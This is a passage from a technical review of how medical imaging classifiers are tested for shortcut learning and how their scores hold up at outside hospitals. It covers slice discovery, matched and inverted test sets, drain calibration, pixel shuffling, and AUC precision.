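Researchers now call this approach slice discovery. Olesen and colleagues compress the network's features to 128 numbers per image, cluster diseased and healthy images separately, and rank the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). They applied the method to atelectasis and examined 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients without atelectasis, ECG cables appeared in 95% of the images from the worst cluster and 10% from the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of the images from the worst cluster and 99% from the best. The network had apparently learned to associate the cables with disease. But the people who labelled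 the cables were not radiologists, and the researchers did not re-test the network on images where cables were equally common with and without disease, so the results point strongly to a shortcut but do not yet confirm it.

Clustering images by a network's own features can miss causes of error, according to Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*. Training pushes a network to discard small irregularities in the image signal, so its features may not record the ones that cause errors. Halimi and colleagues instead cluster images by frequency spectrum, the balance of coarse and fine detail. AUC varied more across these clusters than across random groups with the same sizes and mix of diagnoses, sometimes nearly twice as much. But visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the clusters, so it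 is hard to know what to fix.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) raises the same concern about slice discovery in general, that the discovered groups may mean little to a clinician. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) therefore requires a discovered subgroup to have both a substantial performance gap and a coherent meaning.

### Missing a whole diagnosis

An average score can also hide a model's failure on an entire disease. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings in ChestXray14, and the correct answer was "yes" for half of them. They then repeated the pneumothorax questions on SIIM-ACR, a collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. Each collection supplied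 432 pneumothorax cases.

| Model | Accuracy over all seven findings | Pneumothoraces detected, ChestXray14 | Pneumothoraces detected, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 70% | 38% | 47% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62% | 67% | 86% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52% | 0% | 0% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed even the 144 largest pneumothoraces in SIIM-ACR, while giving fluent explanations of why the lungs looked normal. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times as large found only 19 of the 432 pneumothoraces in ChestXray14. Rewording the question did not solve the problem. When Kale and Bajwa demanded a one-word answer, HuatuoGPT-Vision detected 79% of lung nodules but 6% of pneumothoraces, and its false alarms for nodules rose by about as much as its detections.

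HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL were close to chance overall, so their averages were enough to reveal a problem. MedGemma and Lingshu better show why relying on averages is risky. A hospital choosing by overall accuracy would pick MedGemma, but Lingshu was better at detecting pneumothorax on SIIM-ACR, with a balanced accuracy of 0.81 against MedGemma's 0.71.

Kale and Bajwa did not split these results by whether the X-ray showed a drain. SIIM-ACR X-rays show drains too, and Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, use the collection to study that shortcut. Kale and Bajwa regard the collection as free of the drain problem because radiologists outlined the pneumothorax itself, but drains may still explain some of MedGemma's and Lingshu's detections. The zeros are unaffected, since a shortcut did not help a model that detected nothing.

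### Matching patients with and without hip fractures

Splitting works poorly when many traits are linked to the diagnosis. Patients with a broken hip tend to be old, to have fallen recently and to arrive through the emergency department, where staff may use a particular scanner. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) used matching instead.

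Their classifier had an AUC of 0.78 on 5,970 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York, 207 of which showed a fracture. They then built smaller test sets of about 410 images, each containing all 207 fracture X-rays and a similar number without a fracture. For the matched sets, they chose the fracture-free X-rays whose patients most resembled the fracture patients, matching on more traits in each successive set.

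| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,763 of them | 0.78 | 74% |
| At random | 0.77 | 77% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 66% |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 | 55% |
| Also matched on hospital process | 0.52 | 37% |

Hospital process covers 14 variables, including the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Once patients were matched on these too, the classifier did no better than chance (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). Sensitivity stayed between 74% and 78% throughout, because the fractures were the same and the threshold hardly changed. The decline came from an increase in false alarms. The classifier had been clearing patients whose circumstances did not suggest a fracture, and it could no longer do so when those circumstances were similar for everyone.

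Someone who matched cases only on age and sex would have found almost no change in AUC and might have concluded that the classifier was sound. Public image collections often record little else about the patient. In this study, the hospital-process variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without any image, well above the classifier's 0.78.

This classifier was weak. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and used a network trained on everyday photographs to reduce it to ten numbers, which may not preserve a thin fracture line. The study shows that an AUC of 0.78 can come almost entirely from patients' circumstances, but not that fracture classifiers usually work this way. The Adelaide detector kept an AUC of 0.99 under the same kind of matching, though on fewer traits.

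In the same study, however, a model that used all the recorded traits had an AUC of 0.87, and adding the image raised it to 0.91. This suggests that the images contained information beyond the recorded traits. They may have shown some real signs of fracture, or they may have filled gaps in the records, since the researchers had to estimate many missing values.

### Counting the same evidence twice

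A classifier that relies on a patient's age or recent fall can also mislead a doctor who already knows about them. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture, and a certain combination of age and symptoms is five times as common among those who do. A doctor can update the odds of a fracture by multiplying:

odds after = odds before × L(traits) × L(image)

Each L is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is in patients with a fracture than in those without. The traits alone, with a ratio of 5, raise the probability from 3% to 13%. If the classifier's flag only reflects the same traits, it adds no information, and the probability is still 13%. But a doctor who treats the flag as independent evidence with the same ratio will multiply the odds by 5 again and get 44%.

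Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with naive Bayes, which multiplies evidence in this way. Combining the classifier's output with patient traits gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together and could allow for the overlap. With hospital process included, the figures were 0.90 and 0.91. The losses are small, but AUC measures only how well the cases are ranked. Double counting mainly distorts the probabilities, which determine whether a doctor orders another scan.

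The problem arises only when someone combines the classifier's output with other information. Badgeley and colleagues point out that a program deciding alone could benefit from using information about patient traits and hospital processes.

### Balanced and inverted test sets

When the shortcut is a single known trait, researchers often build balanced and inverted test sets to compare training methods. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* did this for two tasks. In one, networks detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In the other, they detected drusen (deposits under the retina), and the shortcut was an artificial filter that slightly altered the image. The researchers selected the training images so that the shortcut matched the diagnosis in 95% of them. The table gives the AUCs after ordinary training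 and after rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often.

| Task and training | Original test set | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Effusion, rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Drusen, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Drusen, rebalanced | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

For effusion, testing on the balanced set showed nothing new, probably because sex and effusion were only weakly linked in the original set. A balanced set also contains as many pairs in which the shortcut helps as pairs in which it misleads, so the effects partly cancel. The problem appeared only on the inverted set, where the AUC was below chance.

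The drusen result shows that removing the shortcut from every test image may not reveal a network's reliance on it. The network scored 0.99 on the original test set, which contained no filtered images. Its errors appeared only when some images had the filter and others did not. The inverted score of 0.74 is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across five training runs.

The best method overall combined rebalancing with a penalty on the network for mixing information about the shortcut with information about the disease. It reached 0.85 on the inverted effusion set and 0.98 on the inverted drusen set. How much such methods help depends on how often the shortcut matches the diagnosis in the training images. For drusen, they made a clear difference only when it matched in about 90% of images or more, but for effusion several already helped at 70% to 85%.

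*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) found that networks trained on breast MRI use some traits as shortcuts much more readily than others. The networks had to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one. For each trait, the researchers built training and tuning sets in which all the tumour slices came from patients with one value of the trait and all the tumour-free slices came from patients with another. The test slices came from randomly chosen patients. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network.

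| Trait linked to the diagnosis | Tuning set, link present | Test set, link absent |
|---|---|---|
| None (600 training patients) | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Image upside down or not | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopause | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Won and colleagues repeated the magnet and orientation experiments ten times with different patients and got similar results. The network relied almost completely on which magnet produced an image, although people cannot tell this by eye. As in Jabbour and colleagues' experiments, the link was perfect, so the drop to 0.52 shows what is possible rather than typical. The ethnicity network also had fewer training images than any comparison network, which could explain part of its lower score.

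### Correcting scores for the drain

The most direct measure of how much a classifier relies on a shortcut is its AUC on only those pairs of X-rays, one with the disease and one without, where the shortcut favors the wrong one. Kina and Petersen report this for chest drains. They trained networks on X-rays in which 75% of the pneumothoraces had a drain and most of the other X-rays did not. On CheXpert, a standard network had an AUC of 0.995 when the pneumothoraces had drains and the other X-rays had none. When only the X-rays without pneumothorax had drains, the AUC fell to 0.226, so the network ranked a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax above a patient with a pneumothorax but no drain about 77% of the time. On SIIM-ACR, the corresponding AUCs were 0.991 and 0.496.

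Their remedy treats the shortcut as a calibration problem. If pneumothorax is present in 75% of training images with a drain and 25% of those without, a calibrated network starts from a higher probability whenever it sees a drain. Kina and Petersen adjust the scores of each group as if the disease were equally common in both. In terms of odds, with π the prevalence in the image's own group and π* a common reference prevalence,

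new odds = old odds × [π* / (1 − π*)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

With π* at 50%, a score of 0.75 for an image with a drain means odds of 3, and dividing by 3 gives odds of 1, or a probability of 0.5. A score of 0.25 for an image without a drain also becomes 0.5. Scores that reflect only the drain therefore become equal, and any remaining differences come from something else in the image.

The researchers fit the adjustment for each group on the tuning images. On CheXpert, this brought both AUCs to about 0.73. The network had therefore retained some information about the lung itself, which the drain had obscured. On SIIM-ACR, the adjusted AUCs were 0.89 and 0.73. The method also worked with two foundation models that the researchers did not retrain, but it overcorrected. For MedSigLIP, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.76 where the drain helped and rose from 0.57 to 0.87 where it misled.

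Each test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and pneumothorax. An AUC of 0.73 on 25 diseased and 25 healthy images has a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.87. Another network produced the drain labels for CheXpert, and it made some mistakes. A hospital could apply the correction only if it knew whether each new patient's X-ray showed a drain.

### Varying how much a network knows about age

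Balancing the test set is a crude method when a trait is both a possible shortcut and a real risk factor, as age often is. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) change the classifier instead. They add a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features used for the diagnosis. By strengthening or reversing this output's influence during training, they make the features carry more or less information about age.

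They trained 125 networks with different amounts of age information and measured how much each network's error rates varied with age. If networks with more age information have more uneven errors, they conclude that the network uses age as a shortcut. They accept the use of age when it considerably improves performance, and call it a shortcut when it makes errors more uneven without that benefit.

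Brown and colleagues checked the method on pleural effusion in ChestXray14, where patients with effusion were about 3 years older on average. The correlation between age information and uneven errors was 0.22. It rose to 0.67 when they selected training images to widen the age gap to 11 years, and was not significant when they balanced the ages. Average AUC also rose, from 0.882 to 0.901, on the data with the wider gap, so the ordinary score improved as the shortcut became stronger.

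The experiment also confirms that a network can encode information about a trait without misusing it. Among networks that represented age about equally well, error rates differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the data with the wider gap.

The method can also count against a suspected shortcut. In a skin classifier, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, and the classifier was much less sensitive to acne in older people. But the correlation was 0.18 and not significant (p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as acne looking different in older patients. Their conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the correlation they took as evidence of a shortcut for effusion was only slightly larger.

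A significant correlation shows that a shortcut is present but not how much harm it does. The method also requires the training data and many rounds of retraining, so it suits developers but can't be used by a hospital that has bought a finished classifier.

### Shuffling the pixels

Apart from slice discovery, all the tests so far need a suspected shortcut. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate how a classifier will do elsewhere without naming a shortcut or collecting outside data. They randomly shuffle the pixels within each image, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the number of dark and bright pixels. Then they train a new network on the shuffled images. If it still predicts the diagnosis, they attribute its success to differences in how the hospital acquired the images, and they subtract it:

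estimated AUC elsewhere = AUC on the original test set − AUC on shuffled images + 0.5

The 0.5 is there so that nothing is subtracted when a network learned nothing from the shuffled images and therefore scores 0.5. The researchers tried this on 11 pairs of datasets, including sound recordings and written hospital records. The table shows five of the pairs.

| Trained on, then tested on | Original test set | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual AUC elsewhere |
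|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Covid X-rays, public collection to Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT, diagnostic to radiotherapy scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs, German to Russian collection | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Ong Ly and colleagues report that the estimate came within 4 points of the actual AUC on average, whereas the original score was 20 points too high. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that average. Ignoring the direction of the errors, the estimate missed by about 5 points on average, and by 18 for ECGs. On both pairs where the training data came from CheXpert alone, the original score was closer to the actual AUC than the estimate was.

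The subtraction assumes that the classifier used everything a network trained on shuffled images could learn from pixel brightness, which is doubtful. A classifier that recognised Covid perfectly from the anatomy would still lose 30 points if the shuffled network scored 0.80. Brightness can also be a real sign of disease, since fluid makes a lung look whiter. The estimate can be too high as well, because shuffling hides any shortcut that depends on shape or position, such as a letter L or R made of the same number of white pixels. An estimate far below the test score is a good reason to look for shortcuts, but it cannot replace a test on outside data.

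### Objections to re-testing

Matching can remove real medical information. Age affects the risk of a hip fracture, but matching on age deliberately prevents the classifier from using it to tell patients apart. Matching on pain may leave only the healthy patients who are hardest to tell from the sick ones. A matched score therefore measures only how well the classifier separates patients who are already alike in these traits. This is the relevant measure for a doctor who already knows the traits and needs to learn something more from the image. A health service that wants to know how many of its patients the classifier will label correctly also needs the unmatched score.

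Matched sets also change the prevalence, so positive predictive values measured on them do not apply to the clinic. In Badgeley and colleagues' study, 3% of images in the full test set showed a fracture, and 9% of the model's flags were correct. In the smaller random set, half of the images showed a fracture, and 76% of the flags were correct.

The second difficulty is noise, which gets worse as the link between the shortcut and the disease gets stronger, because fewer images break the link. In the marker example, only 250 of the 5,000 diseased images lack the marker and only 250 healthy ones have it, so the largest balanced set has 1,000 images. If the marker matched the diagnosis in 99% of images, the set would have only 200, and a sensitivity of 90% measured on the 50 unmarked diseased images would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. If the link were perfect,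 no balanced set would exist, and the researchers would have to collect new images.

The third objection, and the hardest to answer, is that all these methods except slice discovery and pixel shuffling test only for shortcuts that someone already suspects. A classifier that passes a test balanced for drains may still depend on ECG cables. Slice discovery can suggest new shortcuts, but a person has to look at the images in a cluster and recognise what they share. Drains and cables are visible on an X-ray, but Olesen and colleagues caution that other problematic features may not be.

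## Testing at hospitals that supplied no training data

Testing a classifier at another hospital can expose its reliance on a shortcut that nobody suspected. Patients, scanners, staff and labels all change at once, along with image features that nobody has thought to list. If the classifier relied on one of those features, its score will probably fall. But a fall can have many causes, and someone has to work out afterwards which applied.

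### What each design changes

| Where the test cases come from | What differs from the training data | What tends to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients at the training hospital | Whatever has changed since, such as staff, machines or the mix of illnesses | Referral routes, labelling habits, most of the scanners |
| One other hospital | Patients, scanners, routines and often labels | Whatever the two hospitals happen to share |
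| Several other hospitals | The same things, in several combinations | Habits common to all of them |
| Each training hospital in turn, left out of training | The hospital left out | The team's way of collecting and labelling images |

Data from later patients at the same hospital is the easiest to get, and it shows whether a classifier still works after the hospital changes its machines or routine. It is a poor check for shortcuts, because a hospital that stamps its portable X-rays will probably keep doing so, and a classifier that relies on the stamp would still score well.

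Testing at another hospital changes nearly everything, but it gives only one score, which may be unusual. Rafferty and Rajan trained networks on one public chest X-ray collection and tested them on others. The best network trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, had an AUC of 0.944 on that collection. The AUC of networks trained on PadChest fell by about 0.2 to 0.3 when they were tested on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, two American collections. Networks trained on CheXpert or ChestX-ray14 did better on PadChest than on any other outside collection. A team's opinion of its classifier could therefore depend heavily on which outside collection it chose.

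Researchers can get more from the same data by leaving out each hospital in turn. With five hospitals, they train five classifiers, each on data from four hospitals, and test each on the fifth. Every patient's data is then used in one outside test. But none of the five is the classifier that a hospital would install, which the developers usually train on all the data. The design therefore tests the training method more than the installed classifier, and D'Amour and colleagues found that classifiers trained by the same method can behave differently on unfamiliar images.

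"Externally validated" can mean any of these, or something weaker. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* recommends that researchers state which level of test they ran, because testing on a later edition of the same public collection gives much weaker evidence than testing on patients from several clinics.

### Why the classifier and threshold must be frozen first

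The developers have to finalize the network, the image preparation, the threshold, and the rules for excluding patients before anyone sees results from the outside hospitals. If they adjust any of these in response to the results, the outside images become part of the tuning data.

An external test should use a threshold fixed beforehand. Rafferty and Rajan, for example, kept the thresholds they had chosen on internal data. If testers choose the threshold with the outside hospital's own labels, the sensitivity and specificity they measure won't be those of the classifier that new customers receive. Scores often run higher or lower at a new hospital, and a new threshold can correct much of the resulting error, but the hospital can make that adjustment later with its own cases and measure the result on further patients.

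*Acute Stroke Classification Using Asymmetric Data Standardization* (2026) took the networks that had scored highest on internal data, fixed their settings, and tested them on patients from isolated outside groups. The macro F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and averages over the diagnoses, dropped to between 58% and 62%. Choosing the highest scorers had already made some drop likely.

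Publishing a study's plan in advance makes it harder to change the rules unnoticed. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) set out the training data, three outside groups of patients, the cut-offs and the criterion for success more than a year before the study's results appeared.

### Consecutive patients and hand-picked cases

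A classifier's score depends on how hard the cases are. Suppose a classifier is given pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, and ranks the diseased patient higher in 98% of pairs when the disease is obvious and 74% when it is subtle. If half the diseased patients have obvious disease, the AUC is 0.86. The same classifier would score 0.98 if researchers picked only obvious cases, and 0.80 at a hospital where three quarters of cases are subtle. Doctors call the range of disease severity and type among patients the spectrum of cases.

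The safest way to get a realistic spectrum is to take consecutive patients, meaning everyone eligible in the order they arrived. The score still depends on who counts as eligible. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) reports a test of commercial prostate MRI software on 600 men, which Knott and colleagues presented at a radiology conference that ended in December 2026. The AUC was 0.832 in the 358 men who had never had a biopsy and 0.822 in the 119 with an earlier negative one. It was 0.707 in the 123 men under active surveillance, whose doctors were monitoring a known cancer instead of treating it. The study's reported AUC of 0.813 would have been higher without this last group.

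Hand-picked cases can also be too hard. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave a commercial program ten mock examinations of 30 X-rays each. One of the researchers had chosen the X-rays to be at least as difficult as those in the real examination, and about half showed an abnormality. The program was right on 79.5% of the X-rays and passed two of the ten examinations. That score is a poor guide to its accuracy in an emergency department, where most cases are easier. It is more useful to compare the program with the 26 recently qualified radiologists who read the same X-rays and averaged 84.8%.

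The 79.5% accuracy figure also excludes 41 X-rays that the program could not interpret, mostly of body parts it was not built for. Counting these as errors lowers its accuracy to 68.7%. It helps to check how many images a classifier rejected and how the researchers scored them.

### How far scores fall

Several reviews have collected studies that report both an internal and an external score. The broadest, by Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022) in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, covers deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, looked only at diagnostic algorithms that had been tested on external data. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, did the same for CT and MRI studies from 2022 onwards, but only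 six met their criteria.

Two larger reviews cover narrower subjects. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) is about programs that recognise which view of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) includes voice recordings and movement sensors as well as brain scans.

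| Review | Studies covered | Tested externally | Change at outside sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | 535 | 31% | Average fall of 6%, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss |
| Yu and colleagues | 83, with 86 algorithms | All, by selection | 81% fell, 49% by at least 0.05 and 24% by at least 0.10 |
| Suleman and colleagues | 6 | All, by selection | Median AUC fall of about 0.03 |
| Fetal ultrasound review | 78 | 35% | Median accuracy fall of 0.064 |
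| Pinto Neto and Pinho | 264 | 7.6% | Fell in 8 of 10 comparisons |

If outside hospitals were no harder for these classifiers, about half of Yu and colleagues' 86 algorithms would have scored lower there. Instead, 70 did, which is too many to explain by chance. The two older reviews also agree on how common large falls are. Of the 77 studies in which Kelly and colleagues could compare internal and external performance, 17 (22%) showed a fall of more than 10%. However, the reviews cover overlapping years, so they may share some studies.

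The average falls are harder to interpret. Kelly and colleagues combined different measures of performance, and many of the studies they included concerned outlining organs or tumours rather than diagnosis. They suspect publication bias, because so many published scores were high on both internal and external tests. The brain tumour review adds that teams with strong methods may be more willing to test them at other hospitals. Both effects would mean that the typical unpublished classifier is worse than these figures suggest. But some internal scores were probably too high because of shared patients or tuning on the test set, and that part of a fall is not caused by the change of hospital.

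The median fall in AUC of 0.03 from Suleman and colleagues deserves little weight, because their table gives both an internal and an external AUC for only four studies. For *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025), it lists an internal AUC of 0.95 and an external AUC of 0.91. But that study compared software with the original radiologists' readings at hospitals new to the software, so the 0.95 may be the radiologists' score. Without this pair, the median fall is 0.02.

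The same review describes a more worrying case, a program that looked for neck fractures on CT. When researchers tried it on older trauma patients, its sensitivity barely changed (from 85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. This means that false alarms rose from 6% to 30% of patients without a fracture, an increase doctors would notice every day.

*Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports pooled AUCs of 0.93 for internal tests and 0.90 for external ones. The two figures come from separate groups of 15 and 8 studies, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the classifiers.

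A hospital would most like to know in advance which classifiers will still perform well on its own patients. Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with a larger or smaller drop in performance and found none.

### How precise is an external AUC?

Outside test sets are often small, and the disease may be rare in them. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the standard error of an AUC. Let A be the AUC, D the number of diseased cases and H the number of healthy ones. Then

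SE² = [A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (H − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (D × H)

Q₁ is the probability that two random diseased cases both score higher than one random healthy case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random diseased case scores higher than two random healthy ones. When only the AUC, A, is known, Hanley and McNeil approximate these as Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

When Zech and colleagues tested their jointly trained pneumonia network in Indiana, it had an AUC of 0.815 on 39 diseased and 3,768 healthy cases. This gives Q₁ = 0.688, Q₂ = 0.732 and A² = 0.664, so

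SE² = (0.15 + 0.89 + 255.04) / 146,952 = 0.00174

The standard error is 0.042. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 0.082, so it runs from 0.73 to 0.90. Zech and colleagues published a slightly narrower interval.

Nearly all of the sum comes from the term containing H. H is also in the denominator, so it almost cancels, leaving roughly (Q₂ − A²) / D. The precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of diseased cases, as the table shows for an AUC of 0.815.

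| Diseased cases | Healthy cases | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 390 | 0.083 |
| 39 | 3,768 | 0.082 |
| 39 | 37,680 | 0.082 |
| 158 | 3,768 | 0.041 |

Halving the margin takes about 158 diseased cases, four times as many as Indiana had. At 1% prevalence, finding that many takes about 16,000 consecutive X-rays. Researchers can save work by keeping every diseased case but only some of the healthy ones, which hardly affects the AUC's precision. However, they must choose the healthy cases at random, and they can no longer read the positive predictive value directly from the results.

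A fall in AUC is harder to measure than a single AUC, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose a classifier scores 0.85 at the hospital that supplied its training data and 0.80 at another, each time on 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.07, so the real change could be anything from a fall of 0.12 to a gain of 0.02. Many of the individual falls in the reviews may be noise, although the overall tendency is not. Only 5% of the studies that Kelly and colleagues reviewed mentioned a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many cases a study needs.

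Noise of this size also makes it risky to choose a classifier by its score at an outside hospital. If the scores of ten equally good versions had independent errors of the size calculated for Indiana, the highest score would be about 0.06 too high on average. The real inflation would be smaller, because scores measured on the same images share some of their error.

### Where the score held

SCARLET-1, the study that Saha and colleagues had planned, appeared in October 2026. Its software, PI-CAI-2B, looks for prostate cancers likely to need treatment. The team trained it on about 18,000 MRI scans, and the training and internal test scans together came from 26 cities in 14 countries. They then tested it on three outside groups of consecutive patients. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) and *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026)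 report the results.

| Outside group | Patients | AUC | Agreement with routine diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME, men referred for diagnosis in 11 countries | 476 | 0.86 | 83.0% |
| STHLM3-MRI, screening in Stockholm | 1,108 | 0.89 | 87.9% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM, screening in and around London | 390 | 0.84 | 87.7% |

Agreement was the main measure, because most men whose MRI looks normal never have a biopsy. According to the protocol, about 33% of the men in PRIME, 67% in Stockholm and 59% in London had no biopsy or follow-up to check the diagnosis. Excluding them would have left mainly suspicious scans, another distorted spectrum, so the team kept them and relied on at least two expert radiologists to confirm that they had no significant cancer. For these men, the software was scored on whether it agreed with radiologists, so a cancer that both missed would not count as an error.

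The software met the preset criterion of agreeing with the routine diagnosis about as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would. In PRIME, it agreed in 83.0% of cases, compared with 67.4% for radiologists. Under the protocol, however, the radiologists' figure is estimated from 62 radiologists' readings of 400 Dutch and Norwegian scans in an earlier study, so it does not measure how well doctors read the PRIME scans.

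Yesil points out that the AUC varied between hospitals. It was below 0.80 at 28% of 25 sites and 0.90 or higher at 32%. Differences this large could arise by chance if the sites were small. The PRIME patients came from 18 cities, or about 26 men per city. If 8 of 26 men had significant cancer and the true AUC was 0.86 everywhere, the Hanley-McNeil standard error at each site would be about 0.09, enough to put roughly a quarter of the sites below 0.80 and a third above 0.90. Unless most of the 25 sites were much larger than this, their scores are weak evidence that the software works better in some hospitals than in others.

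The AUC was 0.88 on the best scans and 0.78 on degraded ones, whereas differences in age, ethnicity and baseline risk shifted the average AUC by only 0.02. The researchers acknowledge that the groups in these comparisons were small.

Unlike a good internal score, a result like this makes it unlikely that the software depends on something peculiar to the hospitals that supplied its training data, because it worked in new cities, on other scanners, and in both screening and diagnosis. It would not rule out a shortcut that also works at the new hospitals. The result also applies only to the kind of patient in the test. The protocol excluded men with any earlier finding of prostate cancer, so it would exclude men under active surveillance, the group in which Knott and colleagues' software did worst.

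A classifier can score higher in an external test than in an internal one. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of classifiers for an eye cancer, found three studies with external tests. The AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 in one and from 0.849 to 0.861 in another, and fell from 0.885 to 0.880 in the third. The review suggests that the largest rise may reflect differences between the patient groups.

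Yu and colleagues advise caution about such gains, which can come from leakage or an unrepresentative test set. Pearson reports in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* that one study they reviewed took its outside images from a public collection of very straightforward breast ultrasound cases.

### Reading a drop

When the AUC falls at a new hospital by more than noise can explain, the drop has at least five possible causes, and several may apply together.

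| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The internal score was too high | Repeat the internal test with each patient in only one set and no tuning on test images |
| A shortcut is missing at the new hospital, or goes with the other diagnosis | Compare scores for images with and without the suspected trait |
| The cases are harder | Compare patients of similar severity, or have radiologists read cases from both hospitals |
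| The labels mean something different | Have one panel relabel a sample from each hospital |
| The images are worse | Compare scores at each level of image quality |

Incorrect labels can lower a classifier's score even when it performs as well as before. Suppose a tenth of the patients a new hospital labels as diseased are healthy. The classifier can do no better than chance at ranking these patients above the other healthy ones, so an AUC of 0.90 would fall to 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 0.86. Incorrect labels may explain some of the large drops that Rafferty and Rajan measured, since their radiologists disagreed with many of the labels in two of the collections.

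The choice of measure can also exaggerate a fall in performance. Rafferty and Rajan's PadChest networks lost more than 0.5 in AUPRC when they were tested on the American collections. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence of the finding, whereas it gives an AUC of 0.5 at any prevalence. If a finding is less common in the new collection, AUPRC therefore falls even if the classifier ranks patients equally well.

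Image quality clearly affects a classifier's score when everything else stays similar. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports a study by Coelho and colleagues of nearly 12,500 consecutive prostate MRI exams from one medical centre. The classifier's AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.99 as the researchers required better image quality. But patients with poor scans may differ from others. For example, someone in pain finds it harder to lie still.

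Scanning the same people twice avoids most of this problem. *External Validation of a Previously Developed Deep Learning-based Prostate Lesion Detection Algorithm* studied men who had an MRI at another institution and then a second at the researchers' own hospital. Because both sets contain the same patients, a difference in the classifier's performance must come mainly from the scans or from changes in the prostate between them. Few hospitals have such data, and men whose doctors order a second scan may not be typical.

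When a classifier does worse on outside data, researchers can usually rule out only one explanation at a time. *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) tested a classifier from a single site on clips from several public sources, and its performance fell. The clips came from two types of ultrasound probe, linear and fan-shaped, which produce images of different shapes. When the researchers kept only the clips from linear probes, a gap remained, so the mix of probes did not fully explain the drop.

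What a hospital should do about a low score depends on the cause. It can improve poor scans, or correct wrong labels and repeat the test. If the classifier was relying on a shortcut, better scans will not help, and the developers would have to train it again.

### One external test or repeated local ones?

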